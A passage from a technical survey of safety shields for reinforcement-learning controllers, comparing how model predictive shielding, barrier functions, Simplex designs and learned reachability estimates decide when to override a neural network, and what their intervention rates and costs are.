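The swinging vehicle stays safe indefinitely, but it may never reach the network's target. If the target is x = 1.5, which is a safe position, the vehicle can't get there because the shield rejects every action that could take it past x = 1. The safety proof is still correct, since it only shows that the vehicle avoids failure.

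Kim, Menon and colleagues give a more realistic example. A robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. To avoid the obstacle, the backup controller drives the robot into a pocket in the side wall and keeps it there. With two of the shields, the robot returned to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it avoided collisions but never reached the goal. The third shield also evaluated switching to the backup controller later than the next step. With this shield, the robot waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once and then went on to the goal.

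If the network's proposed actions never pass the shield's check, the distilled controller runs the system alone. The system then performs only as well as that controller, which can be much worse than the shielded network. In Zhu and colleagues' cart-and-pole test, the distilled controller alone took an average of 1,913 steps to settle the system, compared with 681 for the shielded network.

Wang and Zhu bound how far the average reward of the shielded policies can fall below that of the best safe policy during training. One term of the bound grows in proportion to the share of steps at which the shield intervenes, so a network that learns to avoid interventions loses less. The bound does not apply to a finished network. If such a network keeps reaching the edge of its verified region, the designers would have to enlarge the region or change the network.

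## Other ways to choose the moment

Enlarging a verified region in advance gets harder as the surroundings become less predictable. If obstacles can be anywhere, the state has to include their positions, which can quickly make the computation too large. Some shields avoid this by checking, while the system runs, only whether it can still reach safety from its current state. Others rely on a learned estimate of how close the system is to failure.

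### Simulating the backup controller

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes a shield that runs a short simulation at every control step:

1. Predict the state after the network's proposed action.
2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. Allow the network's action if the simulated run reaches a known safe set without first entering an unsafe state. Otherwise, apply the backup controller's action.

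Once the system is in the known safe set, the backup controller keeps it there. For the car, one such set is the states with a positive distance and zero closing speed.

The safety proof is an induction with the same two cases as VELM's. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can safely bring the system from it to the known safe set within the simulated time. If the network's action passes the check, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just simulated the recovery from it. If the action fails the check, the backup controller takes the system from the current recoverable state to another one, which is a step closer to the safe set or still inside it. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays safe if the model is exact.

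This shield can wait as long as its backup controller can still keep the system safe. In the earlier braking example, the car closes at 20 metres per second and a control step lasts 0.1 seconds. If the backup brakes at the full 5 metres per second squared, the shield lets the network hold the car's speed until the car is 42 metres away, the last point at which it can physically stop in time. With a backup that brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the shield steps in at 102 metres.

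Simulation also avoids over-approximation because it follows a single run from a single state. It can therefore accept states that a verified region leaves out, as long as the backup reaches the safe set from them in time.

If N is too small, the shield intervenes too early. Full braking takes 40 steps to remove a closing speed of 20 metres per second. A simulation with only 30 braking steps would end with the car still closing at 5 metres per second, so the shield would reject the proposal even with a kilometre to spare. Computing time grows in proportion to N, but if the shield runs out of time, it can treat the action as unsafe and the proof still holds.

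The backup controller needs a proof only inside the known safe set, because the simulation tests it everywhere else. Bastani therefore trains a second neural network to bring the system to rest and uses a linear controller to keep it there. For a running robot, the second network would learn to slow the robot to a standstill. The robot rarely has to stop completely, because the first network takes over again as soon as its proposals pass the simulation test.

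Bastani tested this on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Without a shield, the main network was safe for 200 steps, the length of its training runs, but over 1,000 steps almost none of the states it visited were safe. The shielded system stayed safe throughout. A shield without the recovery network was also safe, but the cart barely moved because it couldn't leave the small region around rest. The proof doesn't quite cover this test, since Bastani verified the linear controller on a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations.

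### Searching for a better escape

A single backup manoeuvre may stop working while another would still succeed. A car that is too close to brake might still have room to change lanes. A predictive safety filter therefore searches for any sequence of actions u₀ to u_N₋₁ that satisfies

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)
xₖ is safe at every step
x_N is in C

where C is a controlled invariant set, for the same reason as in the stored escape plans described earlier. In the version that Bastani describes, the network may act if such a sequence exists from the state its action would lead to. Otherwise, the filter applies the first action of a sequence that starts from the current state. The filter could also choose the sequence whose first action is closest to the network's proposal, by minimizing ‖u₀ − π(x)‖².

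With this method, the shield can wait to override until the last moment at which an escape of N steps still exists. It requires solving an optimization problem at every control step, which is manageable for linear systems but much harder for nonlinear ones.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) uses a search for a different purpose, to choose a better replacement action. Where the ordinary backup would stop in front of an obstacle, the search may find a way around it. The shield still intervenes according to Bastani's test, with the same fixed backup controller, so for any given network it can't wait longer than Bastani's shield does.

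The planner looks for a sequence of actions a₀ to aₙ that maximizes

Σ γⁱR(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1. R is the reward for each step, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and Q is the network's estimate of the total reward from the end of the plan onwards. Every state in the plan must be recoverable by the fixed backup controller. The shield applies only the first action, then repeats the whole procedure at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the fixed backup acts, so the safety proof doesn't depend on the planner.

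Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, as the planner is given more samples, the reward lost through poor recovery actions falls to within a bound proportional to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps planned. The bound is weak for short plans. With γ at 0.99, planning five steps ahead reduces it by only 5%. In practice, the loss depends heavily on how good an estimate Q is.

In tests with five-step plans on eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened an average of 21 times per run, compared with 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. In the hardest task, the goal was behind two thick, rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. The ordinary backup kept pushing the robot back out of the first opening, and by the end of training most runs with that backup never got past the first wall. The planner moved the robot forward when it could, and the network learned from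 these moves. Training also penalized the network for every action the shield rejected, which probably contributed to the lower number of interventions.

Planning took about 0.4 seconds per intervention, which is longer than many control steps. The code was unoptimized, so a faster version is plausible. The method also needs an exact model without random disturbances.

### Looking five steps ahead

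SPICE, which Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig presented in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2023), also searches for safe actions, but only over a short horizon of about five steps. The weakest precondition of a requirement is the least demanding condition that must hold now for the requirement to hold later. For the car, the requirement that the next distance be positive becomes

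d − vΔ + ½aΔ² > 0

This is a condition on the braking rate *a*, given the current distance and speed. Repeating the substitution gives conditions on a sequence of five actions. The shield then searches for a sequence that satisfies them all and whose first action is as close as possible to the network's proposal. SPICE does this with a model learned from data, which it approximates with linear equations to make the search fast.

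The method does not require the system to be permanently safe at the end of the five steps, so it can miss a failure that is already unavoidable. A car holding its speed at 20 metres per second passes the check if it is more than 9.6 metres from the car in front, because it covers 2 metres in one step at that speed and 7.6 metres in four steps of full braking. A car that was 42 metres away, at its last chance to brake, would pass this check for another 16 steps. At the next step it is 8 metres away, and the shield has no acceptable action left, because even five steps of full braking cover more than 9 metres. The car hits the one in front at about 18 metres per second.

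The same horizon is long enough at low speeds. Below 2 metres per second, four steps of full braking remove all the closing speed, so a plan that avoids a collision for five steps can avoid it permanently. A five-step check is therefore reasonable for a slow robot that can stop almost at once, but it makes the shield act too late in a system with a lot of momentum. Requiring the plan to end at rest would restore the safety proof, but it would make the shield too cautious, because the car could never close much faster than 2 metres per second.

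### Allowing for disturbances

A single simulation isn't enough if wind or friction can change the result. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) use a backup controller that plans a path to a resting state, then corrects its actions to stay close to that path. The shield simulates this controller many times with random disturbances and draws a box around the simulated states at each step. It allows the network's action only if every box lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the known safe set.

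The boxes come from samples, so the guarantee is statistical. With n state variables, the number of simulations N must satisfy

N ≥ (n ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε²

Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a box contains the true state with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The errors add up over the steps of the escape. Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations in their experiments. With that many simulations, four state variables and δ at 0.01, the formula gives an ε of about 0.16, so with seven boxes the bound on the total chance of error exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. The standard theory for boxes has 2n where this formula has n, which would raise ε further.

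Even enough samples wouldn't give a guarantee for unlimited time, because every step brings another chance of an unusually large disturbance. To save time, Li and Bastani also computed the boxes once from a fixed starting state and reused them everywhere, which invalidates the proof. Still, in experiments on three tasks, the robust shield had no safety failures, while a shield that ignored the disturbances was only slightly safer than the network alone. On the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20 percentage points.

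If the disturbances have known limits, a shield can compute reachable sets instead. Schürmann, Klischat and colleagues, in *Formal Safety Net Control Using Backward Reachability Analysis*, combine an advance proof with a calculation at runtime. They first compute the reachable sets of a verified controller. While the system runs, the shield computes where the unverified controller could take it before the next decision. The unverified controller may act only if three conditions hold:

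- the system obeys every safety rule during the interval
- the controller's actions stay within the machine's limits
- the interval ends inside the verified controller's reachable set for that moment

The system may therefore leave the verified sets between decisions, as long as it returns by the next one. VELM's rule is looser in another way, because it also accepts states in the verified controller's earlier sets.

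The calculation takes time, so the shield has to start before the interval begins. It measures the current state, predicts the set of possible states at the next decision under the current controller, and then predicts onward from that set under the unverified controller. If it hasn't finished by the decision time, the verified controller takes over. The system stays safe however long the calculation takes, because the sets for the verified controller are already available.

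Schürmann and colleagues also make the verified sets as large as possible. They fix the set where a manoeuvre must end and work backwards to estimate the largest set from which the verified controller can reach it. An error in this estimate could admit states that the controller can't handle, so they check it by computing forwards with the full dynamics and shrink it until the manoeuvre ends in the required set.

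### Intervening gradually

The shields described so far either accept an action or replace it. A control barrier function lets the shield limit the network more and more as the system approaches the boundary. It is a function h that is positive inside the region the shield protects and zero at its edge. The shield requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all.

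Suppose a vehicle can choose its sideways speed directly, there is no wind, and the right edge of the lane is 2 metres from the middle. If h is the distance to that edge and α is 0.5 per second, the speed limit towards the edge is 1 metre per second in the middle of the lane, 0.5 when 1 metre remains and 0.1 when 20 centimetres remain. If the network commands a rightward drift of 0.4 metres per second, the shield doesn't intervene until the vehicle is 80 centimetres from the edge. After that, it slows the vehicle a little more at every step. A larger α delays the first correction but makes the later ones sharper.

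This works only if the machine can always obey the limit, which is difficult to ensure for a car with weak brakes. Backup control barrier functions solve the problem by defining h through a simulation. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, run the backup controller from state x for a time T and take the smaller of two margins:

h(x) = min{ smallest safety margin during the run, margin inside the backup set at time T }

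The backup set is one that the system never leaves under the backup controller. If h is at least zero, the backup controller can still save the system, so h is essentially Bastani's test expressed as a number. With several backup controllers, the shield uses the largest value of h. It then chooses, from the actions that satisfy the condition on dh/dt, the one closest to the network's proposal.

The shield uses the rate at which h changes, so it has to calculate how a small change in the current state would alter the whole simulated run. It also needs smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum. Close to the edge, the shield gradually mixes in the backup controllers' actions, and at the edge a single backup controller takes over. Rabiee and Safari prove that the system never leaves the region from which a backup can save it. The proof assumes a known model without disturbances and adds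 a margin for what could happen between the simulated moments.

Their method can also train a neural backup controller to enlarge this region. The network may perform badly at first, but this doesn't endanger the system because the shield relies on it only where its simulated run ends safely. Rabiee and Safari tested this on a pendulum with two simple backup controllers, one that held it upright and one that held it horizontal. The best position for the task was a tilt of 0.8 radians, which lay outside the region that these two could protect. After 100 rounds of training, the neural backup had extended the region to include that tilt, and the pendulum had broken no safety rule during training. The pendulum has only two state variables, so the test shows little about how the method would work on a larger system.

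### Adding new proofs during operation

Simplex designs normally fix the region in advance. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues) lets it grow during operation. The region starts as the set of states that a verified backup controller can reach from a small starting set. If the advanced controller's next action would take the system outside it, the shield draws a small box around the predicted state and tries to prove that the backup would be safe from everywhere in the box.

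The proof succeeds if every run from the box avoids the unsafe set and either enters the existing region or settles into a new set that it never leaves. The shield then adds the box and all the states reachable from it to the region, and lets the advanced controller continue. Like the original region, the enlarged one is safe because the system can't leave it under the backup controller. If the proof fails, the backup controller acts.

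The region therefore grows towards the states that the backup controller can actually handle, but only where the advanced controller goes. On a simulated race track, the car needed many new proofs in the first lap and fewer in later ones, and the number levelled off at about 40 per lap. It never reached zero because the car didn't finish a lap exactly where it had started.

Larger boxes mean fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. With the smallest boxes in the test, the shield made 2,945 additions and used the backup controller 123 times. With boxes four times as wide, it made 803 additions and used the backup 268 times. The initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, each new proof took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. If a proof would take longer than a control step, the shield can switch to the backup at once and finish the proof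 in the background, ready for the next lap.

Maderbacher and colleagues' shield can also handle rules with deadlines. In one example, two connected water tanks must never overflow, and if the level in the second falls below 0.12 metres, it must be back at 0.3 metres within 30 time units. The shield adds a clock to the state because whether failure is already unavoidable depends on both the water levels and the time left to refill the second tank.

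### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex architecture, the advanced controller stayed switched off after a mistake until someone turned it on again. VELM's shield returns control as soon as the neural controller proposes an acceptable action, so the two controllers can alternate from one step to the next. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, uses separate rules for taking control away from the neural controller and giving it back.

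They illustrate this with a small rover that can travel at 0.8 metres per second and brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. The shield simulates the network's next action and takes over if the rover would then be closer to an obstacle than

0.2 + v²/3.2 + 0.01 metres

The first term is a safety distance, the second is the braking distance, and the last allows for parts of an obstacle that lie between two sensors. At full speed they add up to 0.41 metres. The backup controller brakes, turns the rover in a safe direction and drives away. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps at full speed, so the shield won't have to take over again immediately.

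A second option is to simulate the network and return control to it only if it would not trigger the shield within a set number of steps. This fits the network's behavior better but takes more computation. Neither rule affects the safety proof, as long as control never returns in a state where the shield would immediately have to take it away.

While the backup controller acts, the network continues to output actions, but they are not executed. The system simulates each one for a single step and uses the result to retrain the network, heavily penalizing actions that would have made recovery impossible. In the rover test, about 71,000 such updates reduced the number of runs in which the network triggered the shield from 100 per 1,000 to 8 per 1,000. The share of runs that reached the target rose from 86.5% to 97%. Continuing the original training for three million more samples helped less.

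Phan and colleagues also compared this penalty with training the network on the shield's replacement actions, the approach Könighofer and colleagues recommend for assigning rewards. On an inverted pendulum, networks trained only on replacement actions proposed an action that ruled out recovery in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with the penalty never did. This is probably because a network trained only on the corrected actions never learns what was wrong with its own. These proposals matter less if the shield always stays in place, but such a network will keep triggering it.

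Their artificial pancreas shows how early a shield may have to intervene. The controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the most the backup can do is stop the pump. It can't remove insulin the patient has already received, and a dose may be given long before it makes the glucose level dangerous. The shield therefore simulates what would happen after the proposed dose if the patient received no more insulin, and blocks the dose if blood glucose would fall below 4 millimoles per litre.

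### Learned estimates of danger

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives a more general measure of how much room is left. Let h(s) be positive if state s is unsafe and negative otherwise. For the car, it could be the negative of the distance. The value function V(s) is the highest h that the system will reach from s if the controller does its best. In a system without disturbances, it satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of V(s′) }

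where s′ is the next state. If V(s) is positive, failure is unavoidable. At 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, V is −10, because full braking would leave the car 10 metres short of a collision.

Ganai and colleagues describe shields that let a learned controller act while V is on the safe side of a threshold and otherwise switch to the action that minimizes V. If V is exact, a shield that checks the next state can delay the override until the last moment when the system can still be kept safe. At runtime, the shield only has to look up a value, because V is computed beforehand.

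Since grid methods can't handle many state variables, researchers train neural networks to estimate V from experience. Reinforcement learning converges more reliably if later results count for less, so one widely used formula is

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over actions of V(s′) }

with γ slightly below 1. This has a side effect that matters for timing. If h is negative in safe states, the formula averages a coming failure with all the safe states before it, which makes the danger seem smaller than it is.

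In the braking example, with γ at 0.99, this formula puts the limit at about 35 metres instead of 40. A shield using it would let the car pass the point of no return. Raising γ to 0.999 moves the limit to about 39.5 metres. The designers could also make the shield step in when V is above −5 instead of zero, but the right threshold depends on the speed. At 30 metres per second the formula gives 74 metres but the car needs 90, so a threshold of −5 would still be 11 metres short. This error remains even if the network learns the formula perfectly, and training errors add to it.

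A learned value function doesn't guarantee safety unless a verifier proves that the states the function marks as safe form an invariant. Clement and colleagues did this for small networks. With such a proof, the exact values don't matter, because the shield only needs the boundary between safe and unsafe states to be correct.

In random systems, a network can instead estimate the probability of failure. Ganai and colleagues give a formula of the same kind:

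φ(s) = max{ 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, min over policies of the average of φ(s′) }

A shield could intervene when φ rises above a chosen level of risk. It would then not have to plan for the worst disturbance at every step, a requirement that would make some systems hardly usable. However, a wrong estimate would again move the boundary.

The size of the disturbances may also be unknown at the start. Two shields in the survey, from 2014 and 2018, estimate the disturbances from the system's motion using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a range of likely values with each estimate. If the wind is stronger than expected, the shield can recompute the value function with a larger disturbance. Both shields use explicit models and grid-like computation, and the published examples had at most four state variables.

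Learned estimates can handle inputs that no grid could cover. A 2021 racing system compresses a camera picture of 192 by 144 pixels and the car's speed into 40 numbers. It learns one controller for driving fast and another for staying safe, and switches to the safe one when the estimated V indicates that the car may be about to leave the set of safe states. A 2022 system takes four camera pictures at a time and handles new surroundings. For such systems, the reachable-set proofs described earlier would need a model of what the camera shows in every possible state. Without that model, the shield's timing depends on how well the network's training pictures match the ones the camera takes.

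## How often shields intervene and what it costs

A shield that acts early will usually interrupt the neural controller more often than one that waits. Researchers measure this with the intervention rate, the share of control steps at which the shield replaces the network's action. Published rates run from zero to 81%. Part of that spread comes from real differences between shields, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers counted and when they counted it.

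### Rates during training

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks, training it five times on each with different random seeds. They compared it with three other learning methods. SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has no safety mechanism, so it shows how much reward a learner can earn if it ignores safety. MBPPO-Lagrangian penalizes expected violations but has no shield. SPICE, the five-step search described earlier, does have one. The two shields intervened at these rates during training:

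| Task | VELM | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 11% | 70% |
| Obstacle on the route | 26% | 34% |
| Driving under a speed limit | 3% | 18% |
| Driving a loop around an obstacle | 17% | 44% |
| Cart and pole | 12% | 81% |
| Cart and pole, rewarded for moving far from the centre | 16% | 55% |
| Cart and pole, rewarded for tilting the pole | 1% | 78% |
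| Molecular network (LALO20) | 49% | 79% |

VELM's network trains in a learned model of the task, where mistakes do no harm. The shield guards the runs in the task itself, which supply the model's data. The first runs have no shield because there is no model yet. After that, VELM took almost no unsafe steps, and overall it took 99.7% fewer than SPICE.

SPICE intervened more on nearly every task and was still much less safe. Wang and Zhu attribute both problems to its linear approximation of the learned model, which can make a safe action look unsafe or an unsafe one look safe. SPICE also misses dangers because its horizon is short. A high intervention rate therefore doesn't show that a shield keeps the system safe, and SPICE's 0% rate on the pendulum shows only that the network's actions always passed its check.

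LALO20 was the only task where VELM earned clearly less reward than SAC. Its starting states lie close to the unsafe set, which leaves the network little room. But operating near the safety limits doesn't always lead to frequent interventions. The task that rewards tilting the pole also pushes the network towards those limits, yet VELM's shield intervened at only 1% of steps.

### Rates for finished networks

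Zhu and colleagues tested their shields on networks that had already finished training. For each of 15 systems they simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or five million decisions. Seven of the networks never failed, and their shields never intervened. The other eight failed in between 8 and 371 runs, and the shields prevented all of these failures. Five of the eight show how much the number of interventions can vary:

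| System | Failures without a shield | Interventions | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon of four cars | 8 | 8 | 0.0002% |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 0.004% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 0.02% |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 0.04% |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 1.9% |

These rates are far lower than VELM's, partly because the networks were no longer exploring and partly because the runs were long. The shielded quadcopter took about seven steps on average to settle into steady flight, and the shield had little to do in the remaining 4,993. If all 185 interventions came before the quadcopter settled, the rate for that period was about 2.6%, roughly 700 times the figure in the table.

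Zhu and colleagues also changed some systems after training and built new shields for them. In the test with the longer pole, the shield intervened 8 times to prevent 3 failures. It intervened 8,748 times to prevent 77 failures when a pendulum was made 0.3 kilograms heavier, and 108,320 times to prevent 203 when a self-driving car had to avoid a new obstacle. A network can therefore depend heavily on its shield in conditions it wasn't trained for, even if it rarely needed one before.

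### Reading a high rate

A high rate can simply mean that the network is bad, as it was for the eight-car platoon and the oscillator.

The verified region may also be too small. When Zhu and colleagues raised the maximum degree of the polynomials in their invariants from 4 to 8, interventions fell by 24% for a pendulum but by only 4% for a self-driving car. For the eight-car platoon, the solver found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

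A third possible cause is an imprecise model. Suppose the vehicle in the windy lane is at x = 0.8, the verified region is [−1, 1] and the network proposes no correction. If the model's predictions are accurate to within 0.1, the next state will be between 0.7 and 0.9, and the shield accepts. If they are accurate only to within 0.3, the range is 0.5 to 1.1, and the shield intervenes even though the vehicle and the network have not changed. Because VELM's error range covers the worst prediction in its data, one unusually bad prediction can cause extra interventions everywhere.

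Researchers can tell whether interventions are due to a bad network or an overcautious shield by checking what would have happened without each one. Shi and colleagues call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation. The share of necessary interventions was on average 10.2% higher for their method, Aegis, than for the shields of Zhu and colleagues. The number of necessary interventions may differ from the number of failures without a shield, because each intervention puts the system on a new path that may bring new dangers.

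### The cost of checking

A shield uses computing time even if it never intervenes. For a vehicle suspension system, Zhu and colleagues' shield left every action unchanged but added 8.7% to the running time. The overhead was between 2% and 10% on 14 of the 15 systems and 21% on the oscillator. More complicated invariants can increase the overhead. For the self-driving car, the degree-8 polynomial reduced interventions by 4% but raised the overhead from 7% to 27%.

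Aegis avoids polynomials. For a quadcopter with angle η and angular velocity ω, its linear controller is

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

and the shield applies κ whenever the network's action differs from it by more than 0.59. Across eight systems, these shields added an average of 1.28 seconds of running time and 0.85 megabytes of memory, compared with 2.76 seconds and 3.34 megabytes for Zhu and colleagues' shields. They were also faster to build, at 112 seconds against 337. The reduction of a third in interventions, from an average of 473 to 313 in 1,000 runs, was uneven. The advantage was largest for one of the self-driving cars, with 139 interventions against 292, and almost vanished for a four-car platoon, with 17 against 18.

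The threshold, 0.59 in this example, comes from simulation. Shi and colleagues try different values and look for the one that minimizes

log(V + 1) − N/(I + 1)

where V is the number of violations, I the number of interventions and N the number of necessary ones. The first term favors safety and the second favors shields that intervene only when they have to. With random thresholds instead, the shields intervened 642 times on average, and 117 of 1,000 runs became unsafe. Without any shield, only 79 did. A badly tuned shield can therefore be worse than none, possibly because switching between two controllers can lead to states that neither would have reached alone. It also means that the record of zero violations with tuned thresholds is partly an experimental result. The proof covers the linear controller, but only simulation supports the rule for switching to it.

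Building the shield also takes time. For VELM, it took from 3% of total running time on the pole-tilting task to 70% on LALO20.

### Slower but safe

Zhu and colleagues measured performance by how many steps a system needs to settle. The shielded network settled all 15 systems faster than the distilled controller alone. The difference was only about 3% for an electric motor, but the self-driving car took 3.5 times as long under the distilled controller. This is a good reason to keep the network, but it doesn't show how much the shield slows the network down, because Zhu and colleagues give no settling times for the unshielded networks.

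In Shi and colleagues' tests, the networks took an average of 13.3 steps to settle without a shield and 23.6 with one, while the linear controllers alone took 25.1. The shield removed most of the networks' speed advantage, which is surprising because it intervened only about once in every three runs. If both averages describe the same kind of run, each intervention would have to account for about 33 extra steps. Shi and colleagues describe the slowdown as a tradeoff for safety but don't explain how so few interventions could cause it. Whatever the reason, a low intervention rate is weak evidence that a shield has little effect on performance.

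### Effects on training

During training, interventions also affect what the network learns. Wang and Zhu's bound on lost reward has the form

average shortfall = O(E + Lξ + εₘ + ε_π)

The shortfall is the difference in reward between the best safe policy and the shielded policies that VELM produces during training. ξ is the intervention rate, and L bounds how quickly the reward can change as the controller's parameters change. E combines ordinary learning errors, such as noisy estimates and too few rounds of training, with the imprecision of the distilled controller. The last two terms measure how far the learned model is from the real system, and how far the policy that collected the data is from the one being trained.

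More rounds of training reduce E, but they reduce Lξ only if the shield also intervenes less often. The O notation leaves out an unknown constant, so we can't use the bound to predict how much reward is lost at a given intervention rate. The experiments fit the general pattern of lower reward with more intervention. SPICE intervened at 54% of steps on average and earned much less reward than SAC on most tasks, while VELM intervened at about 17% and usually matched SAC. But SPICE also differs from VELM in its model and in how it chooses replacement actions, so the intervention rate may not be the only cause.

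Designers can reduce this loss in deployment by training the network with the shield from the start. Brorholt and colleagues found that networks trained this way performed better than networks shielded only after training. A network trained without a shield may rely on actions that the shield later forbids, like the one in the windy lane that aimed for x = 1.5. If it had trained with the shield, that network could have learned to choose the best target inside the verified region.

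Xiong and Jagannathan saw the same benefit on 19 of the 23 systems with published results, which had up to 224 state variables. On the other four, all versions of the cart-and-pole and platoon tasks, the shielded network earned 60% to 76% as much reward as the unshielded one. No safety violations occurred with a shield, while an unshielded learner had more than 3.5 million on the largest version of a task with a drone in shifting wind.

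The larger systems are less demanding tests than their size suggests. Xiong and Jagannathan built them by stacking slightly altered copies of six smaller systems. The largest has 896 variables, took about 49 minutes to verify, and consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter. The copies don't affect one another, so a designer could verify each one separately. The experiment shows that the method can process many variables, but the largest system in which all the variables belong to one machine has 28.

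Xiong and Jagannathan don't report how often the shield intervenes, so it is unclear whether their networks learned to avoid triggering it or to rely on it. The question matters because their networks train on the action the machine carries out, including the shield's replacements. In the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues described earlier, networks that trained only on replacement actions kept triggering the shield.

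### Robots with foundation models

Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data such as text and images, are far too large for current verifiers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore divides a robot's controller in two. A foundation model reads camera images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network combines this list with simple safety measurements, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the action.

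A verifier then searches for inputs where the small network satisfies the safety rules regardless of what the foundation model passes to it. In this certified region, the shield lets every action through. Elsewhere it checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. The certificate is statistical, and in the main experiments the verifier targets 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe.

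Corsi and colleagues tested four controllers in simulation:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Intervention rate | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target on a flat playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

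The shields reduced violations to zero, from at most 2.7% without them. Success rates fell little or not at all for three of the controllers. The exception was the controller that used SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Its success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 88. At that rate, a run of the maximum 500 steps would include five or six interventions. The shield chooses replacements for safety, with no guarantee that they suit the task, and one badly timed replacement may be enough to keep a robot from its goal.

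The SmolVLA controller also had a larger certified region than the custom one, but about nine times as many interventions. Corsi and colleagues explain why the size of the region doesn't settle the matter. They prove that

share of steps outside the certified region ≤ D × μ

where μ is the uncertified share of the inputs and D measures how strongly the robot's visits concentrate in particular places. If the robot visited all inputs equally, D would be 1. A robot that spends much of its time in one small area has a large D, and that area may be uncertified. The intervention rate also depends on how often the network proposes something unsafe there.

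By a related bound, the reward lost to shielding is at most T × D × μ times the largest possible return, where T is the number of steps. For the SmolVLA controller, T is 500, μ is 0.088 and D is at least 1, so the bound is at least 44 times the largest possible return. The bound gives designers a reason to enlarge the certified region, but it is too loose to estimate how much a particular shield will reduce the reward.

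Corsi and colleagues also tested a variant of the indoor controller on a physical robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. Eighteen runs is a small sample, and even a robot that collides in 15% of its runs would have about a one-in-20 chance of completing that many without a collision. The shield was active at 7.8% of steps. This seems much higher than in simulation, but "active" may include steps where the shield checked an action and let it pass, so the figures may not be comparable.

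These robots are also easy to stop. The simulated indoor robot moves about 6 centimetres per step, so its shield can wait until an obstacle is close before intervening. A fast car with an equally good network might need many more interventions, or much earlier ones.

### Rate and lead time

An intervention rate doesn't measure how early a shield acts. Suppose two cars are each closing on a slower car at 20 metres per second, and each shield brakes for 40 steps in a run of 1,000. Both have an intervention rate of 4%, even if one starts braking at 60 metres and the other at 42 metres, nine control steps later.

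None of the experiments on VELM, Aegis, the shields of Zhu and colleagues or of Xiong and Jagannathan, or the foundation-model robots reports lead time, the number of steps between an intervention and the failure it prevented. Wang and Zhu come closest, remarking that some interventions occur well before the final steps, but they give no figure.

Researchers could measure lead time in simulation by saving the state at each intervention, letting the network continue without a shield and counting the steps until it fails. Shi and colleagues already check whether a failure would have followed when they count necessary interventions, so recording the time of that failure should take little extra work. Measuring how much longer the shield could have waited would also require at least an estimate of the losing set.

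## Errors and delays that make an intervention too late

A shield with a correct proof can still act too late if the machine differs from its model or if the shield's information is out of date. In the braking example, a car closing at 20 metres per second has to begin full braking by 40 metres. That limit assumes that the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second squared. If they manage only 4.5, the limit becomes

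20² / (2 × 4.5) = 44.4 metres

A shield that waits until 40 metres would then let the car hit the one in front at about 6.3 metres per second. Even with perfect brakes, a 0.2-second delay before they respond lets the car cover another 4 metres, so the shield has to act by 44 metres. With both problems, it has to act by 48.4 metres.

Designers can allow for such errors by making the shield act earlier, but they first have to find out how large the errors can be.

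### Learning the model from data

VELM doesn't start from known equations of motion. Wang and Zhu obtain them by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits recorded transitions. The formula can combine state variables, actions and constants using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and cosines. For a cart and pole with a control step of 0.02 seconds, one of the learned equations was

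x′ = x + 0.02ẋ

where x is the cart's position and ẋ its speed. This is simply the rule that distance equals speed times time. The equations for the two velocities were much messier. Wang and Zhu prefer formulas to neural-network models because a reachability tool can follow a formula through a whole task without such large accumulated errors. Formulas found this way also tend to hold up well outside the data.

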